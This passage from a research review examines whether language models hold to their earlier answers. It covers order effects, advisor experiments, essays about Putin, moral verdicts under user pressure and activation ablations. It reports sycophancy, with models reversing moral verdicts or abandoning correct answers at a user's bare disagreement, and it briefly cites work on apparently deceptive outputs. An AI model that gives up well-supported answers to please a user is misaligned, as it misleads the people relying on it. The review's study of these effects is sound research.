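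Bessis and colleagues call GPT-4o's pattern a measurement bias. They mention anchoring on the model's earlier output as a possible cause, but they can't distinguish it from the effect of having to respond twice. They suggest replacing the interim rating with a question unrelated to guilt. This control would also help show whether the rating itself matters or just having a reply between the two blocks of evidence. In the dilemmas of Tennant and colleagues, recency appeared when there was a break of that kind.

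The two studies got different results without a break. GPT-4o showed a clear recency effect even when it gave only one rating. This might be because it is older than the models in the dilemma study, or because it had to answer with a bare number while they could reason first.

Instructions to be careful did not reliably reduce order effects. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced its order effect by about 0.32 points but did not eliminate it. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points.

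### Two questions about the same subject

Reordering questions affects people too. In a September 1997 Gallup poll that Kang uses as an example, half of the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy before answering the same question about Al Gore. The other half answered in the reverse order. Among respondents asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest and trustworthy, compared with 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore's lead was 18 points when each man was rated first and 3 points when each was rated second.

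The share of people who said "yes" about one man and "no" about the other hardly changed, at 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. Researchers have found this regularity, called the *QQ equality* (for "quantum question"), to hold approximately in 72 sets of human data. If M_AB is the probability that the two answers disagree when question A comes first, and M_BA is the same probability when B comes first, the equality states that

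q = M_AB − M_BA = 0.

Order can still change how many people say "yes" to each question. The equality only requires that the share of people who answer the two questions differently stay the same in both orders. It attracted attention because a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory predicts it without any adjustable parameters.

Kang proves that a much simpler process can produce the same equality. In this *repetition model*, the second answer copies the first with probability r. Otherwise, the person or model answers the second question as if it had come first. The probability of a "yes" to B in second place is therefore

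r × p_A + (1 − r) × p_B,

where p_A and p_B are the first-position rates.

Suppose 80% of answers to A are "yes" when A comes first, 40% of answers to B are "yes" when B comes first, and the second answer copies the first with probability r = 0.25. The "yes" rate for B rises to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 when B comes second, and the rate for A falls to 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.7 when A comes second. Copied answers never disagree, and independent answers disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The two answers therefore disagree at a rate of 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42 in both orders, so q, the difference between those rates, is 0 even though both questions show an order effect.

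The equality fails if the model is more likely to copy a "no" than a "yes". If the first-position rates stay the same but the model copies a "yes" 25% of the time and a "no" 50% of the time, the answers disagree with probability 0.40 when A comes first and 0.30 when B comes first. The order effects also become unequal in size. The rate of "yes" answers to A falls by 0.22 when A is asked second, while the rate for B rises by only 0.08 when B is asked second.

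Simple repetition does not describe people well. It implies that the order effect on B equals r × (p_A − p_B), so question pairs with a larger difference in first-position rates should show larger order effects. According to earlier work that Kang cites, the correlation between that difference and the order effect is only 0.04 in human data. In the Clinton–Gore poll, an r of about 0.4 would explain both shifts, but it would also imply that about 30% of respondents gave different answers about the two men, and only 22% did. One likely reason is that people who trust a politician tend to trust his running mate, whereas the repetition model treats answers that aren't copied as independent.

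Kang's pilot on the small Qwen model could not identify which process produced the model's answers, mainly because the answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 question pairs. If a model says "yes" to both questions with probability close to 1, it will say "yes" twice whether it copies its first answer or ignores it, so every value of r gives the same prediction. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent did not help much, since 7 of 8 pairs were still nearly deterministic.

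Kang also found that changing which label stood for which answer changed the result of the QQ test for several pairs. If an answer flips completely under one labeling and not at all under another, the average shift is 0.5, which looks like a moderate order effect even though neither labeling produced one. Kang therefore recommends checking that the probabilities are spread out, and balancing the labels, before using the QQ equality to infer anything about how a model judges.

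Larger models also show order effects between questions. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after reading that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, either before or after the rest of the task.

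That change in order had a large effect on the updated estimates of both GPT-4o (r = 0.54) and Claude (r = 0.74), and a smaller effect on people's (r = 0.33). Here, r is a standard measure of effect size with a maximum of 1. When Claude began by estimating how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its updated estimates were 100%, compared with a median of 95% when it made that estimate last.

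This order effect may have made Claude more consistent. In 99–100% of trials, the models estimated that exactly zero nurses perform surgery. If no nurses do, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, so the only consistent answer is 100%. Giving the estimate first may have prompted Claude to apply it. The study did not include a version in which the model saw the question about nurses without answering it, so seeing the question could have been enough. The answers were also probability estimates, and moral verdicts may behave differently.

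### One dilemma before another

The best evidence on carryover between moral dilemmas comes from people. In 1996, Petrinovich and O'Neill asked participants about three actions that would save five people but kill one: diverting a trolley, performing a fatal scan of a healthy person's brain, and cutting up a healthy person for their organs. One group saw the dilemmas in that order and another saw them in reverse. Agreement with diverting the trolley, on a scale from −5 to +5, averaged 2.9 when that dilemma came first and 1.5 when it came last. Agreement with the other two actions hardly changed.

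Petrinovich and O'Neill's own test found no significant order effect in this experiment. The trolley result comes from a reanalysis by Wiegmann and colleagues, who found the same asymmetry in other studies. When Lanteri and colleagues put the footbridge dilemma before the switch dilemma, approval of pulling the switch fell from 94% to 78%. Approval of pushing the man was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

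Wiegmann and colleagues propose that people carry over a judgment mainly when they have just condemned an action and then judge a similar case that they would normally accept. They tested this with a series of five trolley dilemmas in which each differed only slightly from the next, and the results largely confirmed it.

One explanation for the asymmetry is that imagining the push causes an emotional aversion that lingers into the switch case, while calmly weighing lives in the switch case doesn't suppress the aversion to pushing. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) instead explain it by the causal structure of the cases. In the footbridge case, a single chain leads from the push through the man's death to the rescue, so the death is hard to ignore. In the switch case, the rescue and the death lie on separate paths, and seeing the footbridge case first draws attention to the path to the death. Seeing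 the switch case first can't draw attention to the rescue in the same way, because the footbridge case has no separate path to it.

Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tried to separate these explanations. They first replicated the usual result with 162 people. They then replaced the victims with teacups, which should cause little emotion, and asked 311 people whether one cup should be broken to save five. Order still mattered, which counts against the emotional explanation, but it now affected judgments of both cases. People found throwing a cup in front of a toy truck more acceptable after the switch case, and the switch case less acceptable after the throwing case. The causal explanation does not predict this, and Mihailov and colleagues have no explanation for it.

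Unequal copying of earlier answers can reproduce the asymmetry without either theory. Suppose people sometimes repeat a "no" but never a "yes". They would have to repeat a "no" about 32% of the time to match Lanteri and colleagues' data, in which approval of pulling the switch fell from 94% to 78% when the pushing case came first. About half of the participants reject pushing the man, so many have a "no" to carry over to the switch case. Only 6% reject pulling the switch, so approval of pushing would drop by just one percentage point in the other order. Equal copying of "yes" and "no" would have raised approval of pushing from about 47% to about 63%, which did not happen. This calculation fits one number to very little data, so it shows only that a lopsided result can have a simple cause.

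However, no form of copying explains all the human results. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports five studies in which 1,023 people judged pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In one pair, a patient wanted to end his life in a hospital and donate his organs, in one case because of multiple sclerosis and in the other because of depression. In every pair that showed an order effect, the order changed judgments of only one of the two cases. Some of these judgments moved away from the verdict on the preceding case, whereas a desire to be consistent should have moved them toward it. The first case may instead make some feature of the second stand out, but highlighting such features directly did not produce the same shift.

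### The missing experiment on language models

Few studies directly test whether a language model's answer to one moral dilemma affects its answer to the next. No published study seems to have given a model the footbridge and switch cases in one conversation, varied their order, and compared the verdicts with its verdicts on each case in a fresh conversation. Kang's question pairs come fairly close, but each pair concerns two candidates in a single hiring decision.

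A later experiment by Vitali and Banaji also comes close to testing for an order effect. The models first estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot of a plane, using their beliefs about the sexes of pilots and flight attendants. After some unrelated questions, they rated a person who claimed that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's median rating of this person was 2 and Claude's was 1. The medians were the same in a separate study without the pilot problem, so reasoning from base rates first had no visible effect on the ratings.

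This result is weak evidence of the hypocrisy Vitali and Banaji describe, because the models' own estimates hardly committed them to the person's claim. In the hospital experiment, the models nearly always estimated that nurses never perform surgery. If that is so, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and the person's claim is false. Claude's ratings were also so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly have fallen further.

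A proper test would vary what comes before the switch question:

| Before the switch question | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The verdict without carryover |
| An unrelated question and the model's answer | The effect of an extra turn |
| The footbridge story, with no question | The effect of reading about the other case |
| The footbridge question and the model's own answer | The total carryover |
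| The footbridge question with "yes" or "no" written into the model's turn | The effect of the answer itself |

Repeating the same conditions with the cases in the opposite order would show whether carryover is asymmetric, as it usually is in people. Attributing the inserted answer to the user or another model would help separate the effect of commitment from the effect of having any answer in the context. Testing whether a model resists someone who contradicts its verdict requires a different experiment, because nobody disputes the first answer in this one.

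The two trolley cases would be a poor choice for the main test. They are famous, and models' training data may include descriptions of the order effect itself. Models' verdicts on them can also be too one-sided for order to shift them, as GPT-4o's were in Himmelreich's experiments when the prompt described the situation in full. New pairs of dilemmas with less certain verdicts, rated on a graded scale, would leave room for a shift in either direction. The test would also need many such pairs, because thousands of runs on one pair would give a precise estimate only for that pair.

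## Experiments on whether models hold to their own earlier answers

The order experiments found little sign that models keep to their earlier answers, but few of them tested this directly. To find out whether a model keeps an answer because the answer is its own, an experimenter has to change whether the answer is presented as the model's own while keeping the question the same. The table lists four ways to do this and what each explanation predicts.

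| What the experimenter does | Prediction if conditioning is enough | Prediction if the model is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the earlier answer | The pull toward it disappears | The pull toward it disappears |
| Credits the same answer to someone else | The pull stays about the same | The pull weakens or disappears |
| Offers contrary evidence | The model gives up its own answer as readily as anyone else's | The model gives up its own answer less readily |
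| Says that the model chose the answer freely, or that it had no choice | The pull is the same either way | The pull is stronger after a free choice |

Hiding a model's earlier answer measures the size of the own-answer effect but can't separate the two explanations, because answering a question doesn't change the model's weights. Attributing the answer to someone else is more informative, since the answer stays in the context window and only its stated source changes. Tests that present contrary evidence need a benchmark for how much the model should revise its answer, because a model should keep a well-supported answer when the evidence against it is weak. The free-choice test comes from psychology, where people who believe they chose to defend a position shift their views toward it more than people who were told to defend it.

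Passing these tests would not show why a model holds to its earlier answers. People repeat themselves more often than they repeat strangers, so a model trained on their writing could learn to hold to "your answer" more than to "another model's answer" because that is the more likely text. Commitment in this sense is a special case of in-context conditioning in which the source of the answer matters.

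### A choice that nobody wrote down

Hiding an earlier answer from a model removes it only if the model has no other record of it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examines this with a guessing game. The user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model outputs 7. This output does not by itself show that the model had stored 7 during the earlier turns.

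Suppose an experimenter plays the game many times, generating everything at temperature 0 except the final answer, which is sampled. The text before the answer is then identical in every run, and so is the model's state until software picks the token that reveals the number. If one run ends in 7 and another in 3, the difference arose at that last step, so neither run can have contained its own hidden choice beforehand. The model may have favored 7 throughout, but a standing preference is different from a choice made on one occasion. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.

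Shkolnikov ran guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of open models and found that behavior can look deceptive even when the mechanism proposed to explain it is absent. A model that reasons privately could choose the number 7 in its reasoning, but the choice would then be written in that reasoning text, even if the user couldn't see it.

In experiments where a model "changes its mind" when its first answer is no longer in its context, the model is answering afresh rather than revising that answer, so sampling noise alone will produce some switches.

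### Advice from a second model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, combined three of the four tests. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. It first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question and added an answer supposedly from another language model, the advisor, along with the advisor's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advisor agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx". The advisor was fictional, so the experimenters could set its answer and accuracy.

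The second prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Combining these two displays with three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels gave 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

When Gemma could see its first answer and got no advice, it never switched. When the answer was hidden, it switched about 12% of the time, judging from the reported averages. Across all kinds of advice, it switched in 13.1% of trials with the answer shown and 32.5% with the answer hidden. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, although the answer was a single letter and gave no new information about where a city is. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, meaning greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it.

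They calculated confidence from the token probabilities, after rescaling them to match the model's accuracy. Asking the model how sure it is might have measured something else, since Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to one.

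### Too much weight on criticism

The same experiment found an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a model is 80% confident in b, and an advisor who is right 70% of the time says a. The odds of b should fall from 4 to

4 × 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 1.71,

which is a confidence of 63%, so the model should stay with b. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as this rule allows, on average, when the advice was opposing. A drop of that size would take the model in the example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.10 times as far as it should have.

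Gemma switched answers more than half the time, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77, even when the advisor's accuracy was 50%, which is chance level on a two-way question. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told Gemma that it could change its answer, which might read as a hint that it should. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes models too deferential. They add that deference alone can't explain the results, because agreeing advice had little extra influence and Gemma was less likely to switch when its first answer was visible.

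Overreacting to opposing advice and favoring a visible earlier answer can offset each other. When Gemma received opposing advice with its own answer hidden, its final confidence in that answer was 0.30 too low. With the answer visible, its confidence was 0.09 too high. If the experiment had always shown the first answer, Gemma could have appeared to update almost correctly.

The other models showed both tendencies in different proportions. The table gives the share of trials in which each model switched after opposing advice.

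| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Without advice, GPT-4o switched answers 35.2% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and only 0.7% when it was visible. When it received opposing advice, however, seeing its earlier answer made almost no difference. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any criticism. Still, if commitment means keeping an answer against contrary evidence, GPT-4o showed very little of it.

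A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, never followed the advice, so it was dropped from the analysis. The o1-preview sample was small, at 150 questions per condition.

### Testing whose answer it was

Three follow-up experiments, apparently on Gemma 3 12B alone, investigated the cause of the choice-supportive bias. One tested whether Gemma was just copying its first answer. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so its final answers still depended on the question.

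Another follow-up tested whether the bias arises because text in the context window outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights. Gemma answered questions about invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so both the evidence and the first answer were in the window. The bias was about as large as before.

In the last follow-up, Gemma was told that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma switched 33.2% of the time with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. This is the clearest result in favor of commitment, because if the answer's presence alone caused the bias, the bias should have remained.

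However, the new prompt changed more than the source of the answer. It also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to ignore the answer. The ordinary prompt included no such statement about Gemma's own first answer. The comparison would be fairer if both prompts described the answer's accuracy as unknown, or if the new prompt credited the answer to an identical copy of Gemma, which would be a different source but equally reliable.

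*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026. It tested six models, four of them with open weights, according to Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). No published study seems to have repeated the full set of conditions on the leading models of 2026. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a partial test on six recent open-weight models, using three benchmarks. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's input reduced the model's overconfidence without retraining. The source of an answer therefore affects confidence in newer models too, but a more confident model isn't necessarily harder to persuade.

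*Beyond Sycophancy* applies the same kind of test to moral judgments. Models were far more likely to adopt a position they had not initially favored when the prompt described it as their own past judgment. The effect was smaller when the prompt attributed the position to the user, and smallest when it attributed the position to another AI. In a later round, models defended the planted position against the view they had usually held before.

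The effect was large in the older models and much weaker in the five newer ones. That difference is hard to interpret without knowing what changed in training. Newer models might be less inclined to stay consistent, or they might be better at recognizing a planted memory as false. In the second case, the result wouldn't show how strongly they hold to verdicts they did give. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models judge actions more leniently when they believe the actions were their own.

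### Essays about Putin

Psychologists have long studied how people's attitudes shift after they argue for a position they don't hold. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this research to GPT-4o. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. After each essay, it rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. The prompt called the ratings an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to rely on its broad knowledge instead of the essay.

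The instruction did not work. The average rating was 1.04 after a favorable essay, 0.00 after a control essay and −1.03 after a critical one, in standard deviations of all the ratings. Lehr and colleagues recognized that this could be what they call a context window effect, in which favorable text makes further favorable text more likely.

Their second study, with 900 runs, therefore varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In half the prompts, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In the others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind of essay and would find the other more useful. Experiments on people use the same method to make participants feel that they chose freely, even though nearly all of them do what the researcher hopes.

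| Essay | Average rating, no choice | Average rating, apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Having a choice widened the gap between the favorable and critical essays from 1.76 to 2.32, but about three-quarters of the larger gap was present without a choice. People typically show little or no shift in attitude when they are told which essay to write, so GPT-4o resembled them only in part.

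Lehr and colleagues also describe the effects as enormous by human standards, but this comparison is misleading. Their measure divides the shift by the variation within each group. In human studies, that variation includes differences between people's opinions. Here it comes from repeated runs of one model, which tend to give similar answers, so even a modest shift on the seven-point scale can produce a huge standardized effect.

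### What the choice condition rules out

In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Can AI be as irrational as we are*, Lehr accepted that favorable text in the context window would make later text more favorable. He and his coauthor Mahzarin Banaji argue that this can't explain why the choice mattered, because a machine should have no reason to care whether it wrote an essay freely or on orders.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject this reasoning in a letter, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that the context window is part of how the model works, not a rival hypothesis, since every effect of a prompt passes through it, including the effect of offering a choice. They add that models often react strongly to details that seem irrelevant to people. When they tested GPT-4o with essays from different sources, an essay's slant shifted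 the model's ratings of Putin regardless of who had written the essay.

In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny having treated GPT-4o as human. They had written that it mimics human dissonance and that the results do not indicate sentience. The reply also offers new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter.

Cummins and colleagues are right about the context window, but their point doesn't establish which parts of the text matter. The effect of choice is evidence against the view that only the essay's content and tone carry over, and it would be conclusive if the essays in both conditions were equivalent. Lehr and colleagues checked this by having another model, Claude 3.5, rate 600 of the essays on four measures of quality and favorability. Adjusting for the ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. A stronger check would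 be to paste essays written on orders into conversations that offer a choice, and vice versa, so that the essays being compared are identical word for word.

Ordinary inference about an author could also explain the effect of free choice. Someone who freely writes in praise of a leader probably thinks better of him than someone who does it on orders. A model that predicts how the author of an essay would rate Putin should therefore give a higher rating after a free choice, even if it has no tendency to stay consistent with itself. To test this, an experimenter could tell GPT-4o that another AI had written the essay, either freely or on orders. If the other AI's free choice increased the shift just as much, GPT-4o would be reasoning about authors in general.

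The letter's evidence concerns a different part of the result, the main shift, which Lehr and colleagues themselves thought might come partly from context. Most of that shift could follow from an essay's slant, whoever wrote it, while a smaller part depends on whether the model seemed to have a choice.

Models have so far not shown another human tendency, escalation of commitment, in which people often put more into a failing project because they started it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found a slight tendency in the opposite direction in all seven models tested. The test used only five items, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence of a reversal. However, the result makes it less likely that models have simply absorbed the whole human pattern.

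### Moral verdicts under pressure from a user

Huang and Zhang tested whether models keep a moral verdict when the user pushes back. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 240 short first-person stories as "wrong" or "acceptable". They then took each model's own first verdict, added one line from the user and asked for a verdict again. A matched control left out the user's line. The effect of the pressure is the difference between how often the verdict changed with the line and how often it changed without it.

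In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 preliminary runs and kept that verdict in the control. When the user said with fair confidence, but without giving a reason, that the act was wrong, Sonnet 5 agreed.

Across the stories, that kind of opinion raised Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 25.5 percentage points and GPT-5-mini's by 38.1, but did not change Claude Opus 5's. A mild challenge that named no alternative verdict produced a very different ranking. It raised GPT-5-mini's rate only 4.7 points above the control, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the stated opinion. Across ten of the models, how far a model yielded to opinions was almost unrelated to how far it yielded to challenges, so a single number for how firmly a model holds its views would be misleading.

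The stated opinion's effect was about 40 percentage points larger on close cases, where a model's 21 preliminary verdicts were split, than on stories where all 21 agreed. Sonnet 5 had ten close cases, and on those the opinion raised its rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 points. This fits Huang's earlier finding that wording changes a verdict most easily when the model is nearly indifferent.

To test whether the first verdict itself influences the next one, Huang and Zhang compared the control with a "memoryless redraw", in which the model answers as if the first verdict weren't there. Suppose a model judges a story wrong in 15 of 21 runs and acceptable in 6, and its earlier turn contains "acceptable". If the model ignored that turn, it would switch to "wrong" 15/21 = 71% of the time. On average, models given a planted verdict without a rationale switched at 0.53 times the memoryless rate,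 which would be about 38% in this example. When the planted verdict included a rationale, they switched at about 0.4 times the memoryless rate. Every model tested showed some influence of this kind, so the own-answer effect extends to moral verdicts.

But the earlier answer had only a weak pull when the user disagreed with it. When the earlier turn contained a verdict that the model had produced itself but rarely gave, a contrary opinion from the user moved nine of ten models back toward their usual verdict by 32.5 to 76.8 points. They moved back almost regardless of what the user said. The models' resistance to pressure came mostly from their usual leaning, and having already answered added comparatively little.

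A written rationale also helped little, reducing the effect of the stated opinion by only 3.1 points compared with a bare verdict. Filler containing a claim of careful thought but no argument gave much of the same protection. A model that had reasons for its verdict should benefit more from having them in its context.

Yielding is sometimes the right response, as arithmetic problems in the same study show. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it corrected wrong answers far more often than it abandoned right ones. When the user stated an opinion, Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones, and it often switched without showing any new work. Moral stories have no agreed answer that could show whether a model corrected itself or just gave in. But the user's line contained no argument, so a model that reversed a verdict it had given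 21 times out of 21 had little reason to do so except the user's disagreement.

### The missing tests on moral judgments

So far, for moral judgments, Huang and Zhang establish an own-answer effect, and *Beyond Sycophancy* establishes some sensitivity to source, mostly in older models. Neither result shows commitment in the strong sense, in which a model defends its own verdict against contrary reasons more firmly than it would defend someone else's.

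The choice-supportive rise in confidence and the comparison with ideal updating both come from experiments on factual and mathematical questions, and the free-choice effect comes from one model's attitude to one politician. It is unclear how well these findings apply to value judgments more broadly. A question about latitude has a correct answer that an advisor might know, so it can be sensible for a model to change its answer on advice. A moral verdict may be easier to change because fewer facts constrain it, or harder because training has made some verdicts nearly automatic.

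A direct test would combine the two moral designs. The experimenter would place the same verdict in the conversation, attribute it to the model, an identical copy or the user, and then offer a counterargument that human judges or models had already rated for strength. If the model abandoned the verdict equally often in all three cases, in-context conditioning would explain its behavior. If it defended the verdict only when it was presented as the model's own, the result would be the first good evidence that moral verdicts commit a model in the strong sense, though the verdict would affect the model's lasting values only if it persisted outside the context window.

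## Measurements inside the network of how an earlier answer affects the next

The experiments described so far compare what models output. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. This can show how an earlier answer affects a later one, and whether anything in the network resembles a push toward consistency.

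### The residual stream, directions and attention heads

A model represents each token in its context window as a long list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI). The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), information passes between parts of the network, across layers and tokens, only through this stream. An earlier "Yes" can therefore affect a later answer only through the residual stream.

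A list of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space with 2,880 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers, such as raising the fifth by 2 and lowering the ninetieth by 1. *Cosine similarity* measures how alike two directions are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

*Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares a head's search to a question about the preceding text, such as what was said earlier about the thing now being discussed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head can use only what the network has computed about earlier tokens before that head's layer.

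*Ablation* means disabling part of a network to see what depends on it. To ablate a direction, researchers replace a state's position along it with a typical value and leave the rest of the state unchanged. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the direction is the first coordinate, with a typical value of 0.5, the ablated state is (0.5, 4). If ablating the chosen direction removes an effect but ablating a random direction does not, the effect depended on the information along the chosen direction.

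### Measuring the coupling

Armstrong used these methods on 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. He wrote six yes/no questions for each of four topics (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and asked them about 30 examples of each topic, such as chess or university professors. The six questions form 30 ordered pairs for each of the 120 examples, or 3,600 pairs in all. In the main system prompt, he told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey.

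For each pair, Armstrong measured the coupling, which is how much the log-odds of a "yes" to the second question rise when the inserted first answer is "Yes" instead of "No". The table gives invented numbers for three questions that might follow "Is chess a sport?"

| Next question | Chance of "yes" after "Yes" | Chance of "yes" after "No" | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is chess physically demanding? | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.35 |
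| Is chess mainly a hobby? | 0.40 | 0.70 | −1.25 |
| Is chess a game? | 0.90 | 0.97 | −1.28 |

The last two rows have similar couplings, but the model would nearly always call chess a game either way, while its usual answer to the hobby question would change.

In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the next question by 0.06 to 0.22 on average. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, with an average change of 0.71. Many question pairs left little room for a change. In about two-thirds of them, the instruction-tuned models (those trained as chat assistants) gave one answer at least 99% probability when asked the later question alone.

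### One direction carries most of the effect

Armstrong then calculated the difference between the residual stream at the "Yes" token and at the "No" token, which he calls the question's *commitment direction*. He used a conversation containing only that question, so the direction includes no information about how the answer affects other questions.

Even so, the similarity of two questions' directions predicted their coupling. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models, on entities that Armstrong had not used to choose which layer to examine. It was generally higher in larger models. The correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after he controlled for the similarity of the questions' wording and of the model's states before answering.

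The similarity of two directions is the same whichever question comes first, so this measure could not predict an effect that depends on the order of the questions. In people, for example, judging the footbridge case changes later verdicts on the switch case, but not the reverse.

For the ablation test, Armstrong averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction for each model. Ablating this direction across a band of layers left at most 15% of the coupling in any model, and at most 17% in any subset of pairs grouped by the model's confidence. Ablating a random direction left at least 75%.

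The conversations are identical except for the answer token, so all of the coupling must pass through the difference between the two tokens. The result is informative because a single direction is enough for questions about chess, kale, penguins and politicians. When Armstrong estimated this direction for each topic using only the other three, the rest of an answer's trace carried at most 16% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models.

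The direction may largely record which word appeared, since it is an average difference between a "Yes" and a "No". Armstrong ablated it everywhere in the conversation, including in the later question, and this also changed answers to questions with no earlier answer before them. Even in the gentler version of the ablation described below, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer to only 66% of single questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to answer yes or no.

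The ablation also made some models worse at predicting ordinary text. Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 15 times its normal value. Most of the damage came from altering the first token, on which many models concentrate their attention. When the ablation skipped that token, it removed the coupling about as well, and perplexity rose by only 10% in Gemma-2-27B and by 1.3% or less in the other 18 instruction-tuned models.

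Armstrong calls the whole effect "self-commitment", but in this report's terms it is an own-answer effect. Kumaran and colleagues varied whose answer the model saw, but Armstrong always put the earlier answer in the model's turn, so the same direction might carry the influence of a "Yes" from the user just as well.

### Many attention heads in large models, few in small ones

Armstrong also looked for the attention heads that bring the earlier answer into the later computation. He copied the outputs of chosen heads from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation and measured how much of the coupling they reproduced. The ten most important heads reproduced all of it in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, 41–79% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28–40% in the two largest. Ten random heads reproduced at most 10%.

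A researcher could therefore disable the effect in a small model by finding and turning off a few attention heads, but the same approach would probably miss most of the effect in a large model. Models may yield to persuasion from other people through a different mechanism. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) found that a sparse set of heads in the middle layers controls whether persuasion makes a model give up a correct factual answer. It is unknown whether those heads also respond to the model's own earlier answers.

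### Consistency or contrast

In 15 of the 22 models, fewer than half of the couplings were positive, so an earlier "Yes" more often lowered than raised the chance of a later "Yes". Kang's repetition model, in which models tend to repeat their earlier answers, implies that every coupling is positive, but this was true only of Qwen3-0.6B.

A negative coupling can still be consistent if the two answers conflict. For example, someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable. But it would be odd for a model to become less willing to call lawyers trustworthy because it has just called them honest. That would be a *contrast effect*, in which giving one answer makes the model less likely to give another that fits with it.

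The list of questions allows a rough check. For animals and social groups, five of the six questions concern broadly favorable traits, such as being cute or competent, and one an unfavorable trait (being dangerous or overpaid). Pairs of favorable traits therefore make up about a third of all pairs. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, only 12% of all couplings were positive. Even if all of these came from pairs of favorable traits, nearly two-thirds of those pairs would lack a positive coupling.

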